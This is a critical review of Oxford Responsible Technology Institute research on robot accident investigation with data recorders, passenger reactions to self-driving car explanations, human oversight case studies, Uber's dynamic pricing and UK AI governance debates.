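Winfield and colleagues call the zeros in the log "clear and unambiguous evidence" of a power loss, but later in the paper they explain that a row of zeros could also mean the recorder had failed. The recording had already gone partly wrong that day. The witnesses resolve the doubt, because Paul said the exoskeleton had stopped responding and the paramedic found it stiff. The high-confidence conclusion about the fall is probably right, but it depends on both the log and the testimony.

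The investigators concluded that the power failed during a lift, but for safety the team had cut it when the volunteer was not moving a box. The investigators took their conclusion from the script. The elbow readings from just before the zeros might have contradicted it.

To remove the ambiguity, the investigators and the team proposed a "heartbeat", a regular log entry showing that the robot was on and working. If the heartbeat stopped while the recorder kept running, investigators would have good reason to think the robot had failed. In this trial, however, the recorder was a laptop that received its data by Bluetooth, so a broken connection might also have stopped the heartbeat. Macrae and Hughes also found the log hard to understand and asked for a tool that could plot values over time or replay the robot's movements. In hindsight, they would have liked to have an exoskeleton expert on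 their team and to read the log before the interviews so they could ask better questions, although they recognised that a log can be persuasive even when it records only part of what happened.

The team called the trial "a huge success" in the Responsible Technology Institute's *Successful accident investigation for RoboTIPS project*. It was a success as a rehearsal, because people who had to use the recorder under something like real conditions came up with the heartbeat and the display tool, two useful ideas missing from the 2022 draft standard.

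The trial was a much weaker test of whether the recorder helps. Winfield and colleagues conclude that the recorder played a critical role, but they ran the trial once and did not compare it with an investigation that had no recorder. The interviews alone would have supported the first two recommendations, and perhaps the third. The team could have measured the difference with little extra effort by asking the investigators to write down their conclusions after the interviews and again after reading the log. A second pair of investigators, working only from the interviews, would have made an even better comparison.

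Macrae's part in the trial also limits what it can show. He had helped to write the framework and has long experience of investigating accidents in aviation and healthcare. His success is evidence that such an expert can use the framework, but it doesn't show whether a safety officer at a care home could, which matters more if robot accidents become common.

Winfield and colleagues accept that their trial lacks the strict repeatability of a scientific experiment, but reply that the same is true of any experiment with real people and real robots. They are right, since no two performances will be identical. In 2019 Webb and colleagues already expected recorders to produce different data in scenarios designed to be the same. But researchers normally deal with this variation by running more trials and comparing groups. Being unable to repeat a trial exactly doesn't justify drawing a general conclusion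 from one run.

### Explanations for passengers

Omeiza's research on self-driving cars includes the comparisons that the staged accidents lack. It is also relevant to the team's hope that robots will one day explain their actions to users. *A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) examines whether passengers benefit from detailed explanations when the car sometimes misidentifies what is around it.

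They put 39 people, aged 18 to 59, in a driving simulator with a virtual reality headset. Each person took three automated rides of about four minutes, and the researchers varied the order. The car announced what was on the road and gave reasons for its actions, such as "Stopping because cyclist stopped on my lane." The rides differed in what the passengers heard:

- **Vague:** The car spoke only of "vehicles", "road users" and "traffic signs", which hid any mistakes.
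- **Specific, few errors:** The car named things precisely and got 1 explanation in 22 wrong, for example by calling a car a van.
- **Specific, many errors:** The car got 12 explanations in 24 wrong, for example by calling a pedestrian a cyclist.

The car drove safely on every ride, and the mistakes never affected its driving. After each ride, passengers rated their feelings on seven-point scales. They could also press a button during the ride whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe. The average results were:

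| Measure | Vague | Specific, few errors | Specific, many errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take control | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

The clearest result is that passengers were significantly more anxious on the ride with many errors than on either of the others (p = 0.003 against the vague ride and p = 0.01 against the ride with few errors, after correction for multiple comparisons). They also pressed the button more often. One wrote that the car's false statements caused slight anxiety and a wish to take over, then added, "But nevertheless, I felt safe in the vehicle".

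Detail by itself made little difference. Omeiza and colleagues write in their summary that vague explanations led to lower feelings of safety, but the averages for the vague ride and the ride with few errors are almost identical, and the difference is not significant. They had predicted that passengers would feel safer when vague explanations hid the errors. The results do not confirm this either, although the vague ride and the ride with many errors differed by about one point in the predicted direction. With only 39 people, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

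An earlier paper, *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (2023), compared only vague and specific explanations. It too reports no significant difference in perceived safety or anxiety, but it does report one in the wish to take control (p = 0.037). It probably doesn't independently confirm the later paper's results, because identical reliability scores for the safety and anxiety questions suggest that both papers draw on the same rides.

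The experiment suggests that a car that often misidentifies things will worry its passengers if it describes those things in detail. This doesn't mean designers should make the explanations vague. Omeiza and colleagues deliberately made the errors harmless, so the extra anxiety in the simulator was unnecessary, but passengers in a real car could not know whether an error was harmless. If a car mistook pedestrians for cyclists on a real road, some anxiety would be reasonable, and a vague explanation would keep passengers calm by hiding a fault they might want to know about.

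## Case studies, policy advice and public consultation

Experiments on a single robot or car journey leave out the employers, budgets and regulators that surround a machine in ordinary use, so members of the institute have used case studies to examine them. They also advise companies and policymakers, and have tried to involve the public.

### Three systems with a human in charge

*Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* (Salvini, Reinmund and colleagues, 2023) compares three automated systems that people were supposed to keep under control, in social care, aviation and road vehicles. For the social care case, a member of the team spent five months at an English local authority, working with the group introducing the system. The other two cases rely on published sources.

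The local authority wanted to prevent falls among older people. Its software searches care workers' case notes for signs of risk, such as the word "fall". A model then estimates how likely each person's notes are to mention a risk of falling in the next nine months. If the estimate is high enough, a call centre phones the person, asks a set list of questions and offers help such as exercise classes.

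UK data protection law gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions that a computer makes alone. The project group could not agree on which decision this right applied to. Members often reminded each other that a human chose the care during the phone call. But a colleague who handled data privacy thought that passing the prediction to the call centre might already count as a decision.

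They also disagreed about what the human should check. A care worker could read the notes of everyone the model had flagged, which the group thought disproportionate, or staff could use a spreadsheet to remove people who had died or moved into a care home. Either check would catch people the model had wrongly included but not those it had missed, and the authority's risk assessment did not cover this problem. An organisation can therefore put a human in the loop and still leave the more dangerous kind of error unchecked.

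The model predicts what care workers will write rather than who will fall, so it probably also underestimates the risk for some people who rarely see a care worker. The supplier kept its language software secret, so the researchers could not tell whether the software would treat a note saying that someone was *not* at risk of falling as a warning.

The aviation case is the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which used no machine learning, to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane might stall. MCAS relied on one sensor although the plane had two, and flight recorder data showed that their readings differed by about 20 degrees. Boeing assumed that pilots would step in if MCAS failed, but had not told them it existed. Salvini and colleagues conclude that human control depends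 on choices engineers and managers make years before pilots fly the plane.

The third case concerns systems that check whether a driver is watching the road while the car partly drives itself. Drivers have a reason to fool these systems, since they bought the automation to have less to do. In tests by the American Automobile Association, drivers could stay continuously distracted for 5.65 minutes in cars that monitored them through the steering wheel, against 2.25 minutes in cars that used cameras. United Nations rules require better monitoring in more highly automated cars. A manufacturer could therefore avoid the stricter rule by keeping its car in a lower category while continuing to add automation.

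Salvini and colleagues recommend that designers decide early what a human check can realistically achieve, and that organisations assess risks before using a system and share the results with everyone affected. The advice is sensible, but three hand-picked cases cannot show how common such failures are. Only the social care case adds new evidence, and the paper discloses that the consultancy involved in it partly funded Reinmund's doctorate.

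### Responsible innovation inside a research project

Another case study is relevant to the complaint that responsible innovation is too vague to follow. The University of Oxford's *Marina Jirotka : Publications* lists it as a 2023 paper by Zhao, Patel and colleagues, including Jirotka. They applied the AREA framework in an interdisciplinary project between 2019 and 2021 by holding monthly workshops, logging the discussions and analysing the logs.

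An outsider could check whether a team holds a monthly meeting and keeps a written record, so the framework does not have to stay vague. But the researchers were studying themselves, and several specialise in responsible innovation, so an ordinary engineering team might find the framework much harder to apply. The study is also no answer to the complaint that the approach is voluntary, because this team had volunteered.

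### Uber's dynamic pricing

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) examined how Uber's software sets pay for British drivers. It provides the most substantial data, but it is not the institute's own work. Binns and colleagues presented it in June 2025, four months before Binns became co-director, and it had funding from the Oxford Martin School, another part of the university.

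Uber used to keep a fixed share of each fare, first 20% and later 25%. Under dynamic pricing, which Uber introduced in London in February 2023, its software sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for every trip. Drivers stopped seeing the fare in their weekly reports, and Uber forbids them to ask passengers what they paid.

The researchers got around this by using data protection law, which entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, had helped hundreds of drivers request theirs. Of these, 258 volunteered their records, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Drivers also helped choose the questions, partly in a workshop that 15 of them attended.

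| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hourly pay, including time spent waiting for jobs | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay, excluding waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's surplus per hour of driving | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after, adjusted for inflation but not for costs such as fuel. Uber prefers to exclude waiting time, but an employment tribunal included it, and the Supreme Court upheld that view in 2021. This matters because in most months since 2023 drivers have spent more time waiting than carrying passengers. The surplus is what Uber keeps after paying the driver, before its other costs. The earlier figure covers January 2020 to February 2022.

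Uber has said that its average share of fares is stable, and the mean in the study is still 25%. Its surplus could rise anyway because it now takes a larger share of expensive trips. If Uber keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its average share is 25%, but it keeps £17 of the £50, or 34%. On some real trips Uber kept more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

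These findings about shares are the most secure, since they follow directly from the new way of setting prices. The fall in pay is harder to interpret. Many new drivers had joined, which could have lengthened the waiting times by itself, and Binns and colleagues say they cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing. Their volunteers may also have had more trouble with Uber than most of its roughly 100,000 British drivers. Binns and colleagues do not say whether they adjusted the surplus for inflation, which was high between the two periods, so the real increase may be well below the reported 38%.

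To check whether the new drivers had distorted the averages, the researchers looked separately at 114 people who had driven throughout the two years. Ninety-three earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. The group's average hourly pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07. The paper describes this as a larger drop than the one among all drivers, but the published figures show a smaller one, 8% compared with 14%. Perhaps the team adjusted only one of the two comparisons for inflation.

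The claim that pay became unpredictable is the weakest. Binns and colleagues built statistical models from one year's trips and tested them on later years. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average. The 2022 model scored −54 on trips from 2023, which they take as a sign that drivers' experience had lost its value. Yet the 2017 model scored 0.79 on the same trips, and the 2019 model scored 0.83 on trips from 2024. If dynamic pricing had ended the old patterns, those models should have failed too. Part of the 2022 model's result may be due to a change in the data, because Uber redefined one of its fare fields in February 2022.

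That change also left the researchers with no usable fare data for a year. Accident investigators would have the same problem with a robot's log. A right to see the records is less useful if the company can change what they mean without telling anyone.

Worker Info Exchange has used the findings in its campaigns, including a call for cities to publish better data on ride-hailing. Uber began to show drivers its average weekly share in December 2024, before the study came out, so the change can't be credited to the study.

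### RoAD, RAILS and RAKE

RoAD, the project on data recorders in self-driving cars, studied whether the recorded data would be useful in a legal investigation and how such use would affect a no-blame safety culture. It also covered privacy, the law on access to the data, and public acceptance. A 2022 paper by Ten Holter, Kunze and colleagues, *Responsible innovation; responsible data*, probably came out of this work, since its subject and authors match. It appeared in the journal that Jirotka co-edits.

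RAILS addresses a problem that recorders do not solve, which is that safety checks normally rely on a machine continuing to behave as it did in the test. A system that keeps learning may change its behaviour, and even one that doesn't learn may meet roads or weather that nobody tested. The University of Oxford lists self-driving cars and drones as the project's main examples. According to the Oxford Robotics Institute, RAILS was meant to extend RoAD's work from data to processes such as risk assessment. Processes are the right focus, because a single assessment before sale does not cover how a car will behave three years later. The team's public output includes a post in the Responsible Technology Institute's *Responsible AI*, subtitled "let's make driving boring again", on how people understand and experience responsibility.

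RAKE had the more practical aim of getting existing knowledge about responsible innovation into use, especially in business. To find out whether the results of the prompt-card trial at Kainos would apply elsewhere, the team began a survey of other companies that sell or use AI. Responsible AI UK described the survey as still under way. The team also presented its work at an online workshop in April 2025, which led to Responsible AI UK's *Frameworks and Toolkits* (2025), a white paper on how organisations should develop and use such tools. The survey matters more than the white paper, since one sympathetic firm is a poor guide to others. However, it is easier to establish through a survey whether companies like the cards than whether the cards improve their products.

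### From principles to regulation

The institute's broader case for governing AI goes back to *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2018). Winfield and Jirotka counted ten sets of ethical principles for robots and AI, seven of them from 2017, and found little evidence that anyone had put them into practice.

They propose turning principles into standards and, where necessary, standards into regulation. The principle that a care robot should be safe, for example, underlies ISO 13482, an international standard with specific safety requirements. A regulator can then refuse to license a robot that doesn't meet the standard. Governments can also put pressure on suppliers without a new law by buying only from those that meet a standard.

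Winfield and Jirotka want companies to publish a code of conduct, protect whistleblowers, train all their staff in ethics, assess the ethical risks of every new product, and be open about how they do these things. They add that senior managers must sincerely value these practices, but admit that sincerity is hard to prove.

The paper's central claim is that good governance is essential to public trust. It supports this mainly by analogy with air travel, which people trust partly because of tough certification and public accident investigations. The paper was published on 15 October 2018. The first crash of a 737 MAX happened two weeks later, and it emerged that the American regulator, short of resources, had left much of the certification work to Boeing. Standards and regulation were in place, but the regulator depended on the company it was supposed to check. The investigations did find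 the cause, which supports the paper's point about accident investigations.

Winfield and Jirotka also cite European surveys. In 2014, 89% of respondents thought that autonomous systems needed careful management, and 82% of those with experience of robots viewed them positively, compared with 60% of those without. The surveys are evidence that people want oversight, but not that oversight makes people trust robots more. The gap between 82% and 60% might mean that people who like robots are more likely to use them.

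### Who should investigate robot accidents

In 2020, Winfield and colleagues considered who would investigate an accident involving a social robot in Britain, which had a specialist branch for air accidents but none for social robots. An accident in a care home could go to the Care Quality Commission, which regulates care in England, or to the Health and Safety Executive, which covers workplaces. Winfield and colleagues doubted that either had the necessary expertise. They proposed that both create robot accident investigation branches, and that the body then investigating healthcare accidents do the same for surgical and healthcare robots. More urgently, they wanted somebody to record all such accidents and near misses, so that there would at least be statistics.

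The proposal uses bodies that already have legal powers and know the settings. But both regulators can also prosecute, so a care worker might not speak freely to a branch of an organisation that could take her employer to court. Three small branches would also each investigate only a few robot accidents. A single independent unit, modelled on air accident investigation, would gain experience faster and keep investigation separate from blame, as the team wants.

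Winfield and colleagues suggest a team with an independent lead investigator, independent experts on robots and human-robot interaction, a senior manager from the accident site, and a senior engineer from the manufacturer. The manager and the engineer have knowledge that the others need, but they also have something to lose. In April 2018 Winfield had co-written a *Guardian* article whose headline said that self-driving car companies should not investigate their own crashes. It would be safer to question the manager and the engineer as witnesses, as the investigators did with the manufacturer's expert in the exoskeleton trial.

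### The debate over a UK AI Act

Jirotka and Grieman contributed to *Does the UK need an AI Act?*, a symposium of short opinion pieces in the New Statesman from June 2025. They wrote that the government was investing in AI but hesitating to regulate it, for fear of "hobbling a potential cash cow". They argued that this left each sector to manage alone, without enough regulators who understand AI, even though problems such as bias, privacy and environmental impact cut across sectors. They added that companies might avoid a smaller market with unclear rules.

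They asked for clarity soon but did not propose a bill. They called a regulator "one way to tackle these issues" but left open whether it should coordinate existing bodies or act directly, and how strictly it should enforce the rules.

In the same symposium, Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change argued against a broad act. He wrote that AI poses different risks in different settings, so a single law would handle many of them badly and burden harmless uses. He preferred to give existing regulators more money, technical skill and legal powers, and to pass a narrow bill covering only the most advanced models.

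Both sides think that existing regulators lack expertise, and Jirotka co-wrote the proposal to put investigators inside them. They disagree about problems that don't belong to any one sector. If a general-purpose model is biased, a bank's regulator and a hospital's regulator might each have to discover it separately, which supports Jirotka and Grieman's position. Robot accidents support Mökander's, because they happen in particular places that often already have a regulator.

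At the time of the symposium, Britain had no general AI law. In 2023 the previous government had ruled one out for the time being, and the bill its successor had announced was to cover only future, highly advanced models. Those plans may have changed since. A related law, the Data (Use and Access) Act, passed in June 2025 and loosened the restriction on fully automated decisions that had caused much debate in the falls project.

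### Public engagement

The institute has spoken to politicians and the public in several ways, but has published little about the results. On 9 February, apparently in 2023, the RoboTIPS team presented its draft standard for the ethical black box at a parliamentary roundtable to get comments from robotics experts and policymakers. The All-Party Parliamentary Group on Data Analytics co-hosted the event, Lord Holmes of Richmond chaired it, and Lord Clement-Jones spoke alongside Jirotka and Winfield. The institute names the speakers but reports no comments or commitments. All-party groups are informal and cannot make law, so the meeting shows that the team had access to interested peers, but not that it influenced policy.

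There is even less evidence that the Responsible Technology Institute's animations have had an effect. The institute launched one in January 2022, from a project called ReEnTrust, about the algorithms people encounter online. A later film covered the possible impacts of quantum computing, and a series of videos is about how humans and machines work together. These films may well help people who know nothing about the subject, but the launch notices don't include viewing figures or any indication of whether viewers understood more or changed their minds.

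The community lab at Upper Norwood Library in south London was the most ambitious plan, because it aimed to develop ways for residents to make decisions about AI together. The Responsible Technology Institute planned five sessions for 2023, each on one aspect of AI and led by experts from the institute and ORBIT. The project page describes the sessions only as a plan and gives no findings. The format also risks leaving residents mostly listening to an expert. The lab would count as consultation only if it recorded what residents wanted and somebody with power over a real system had to respond.
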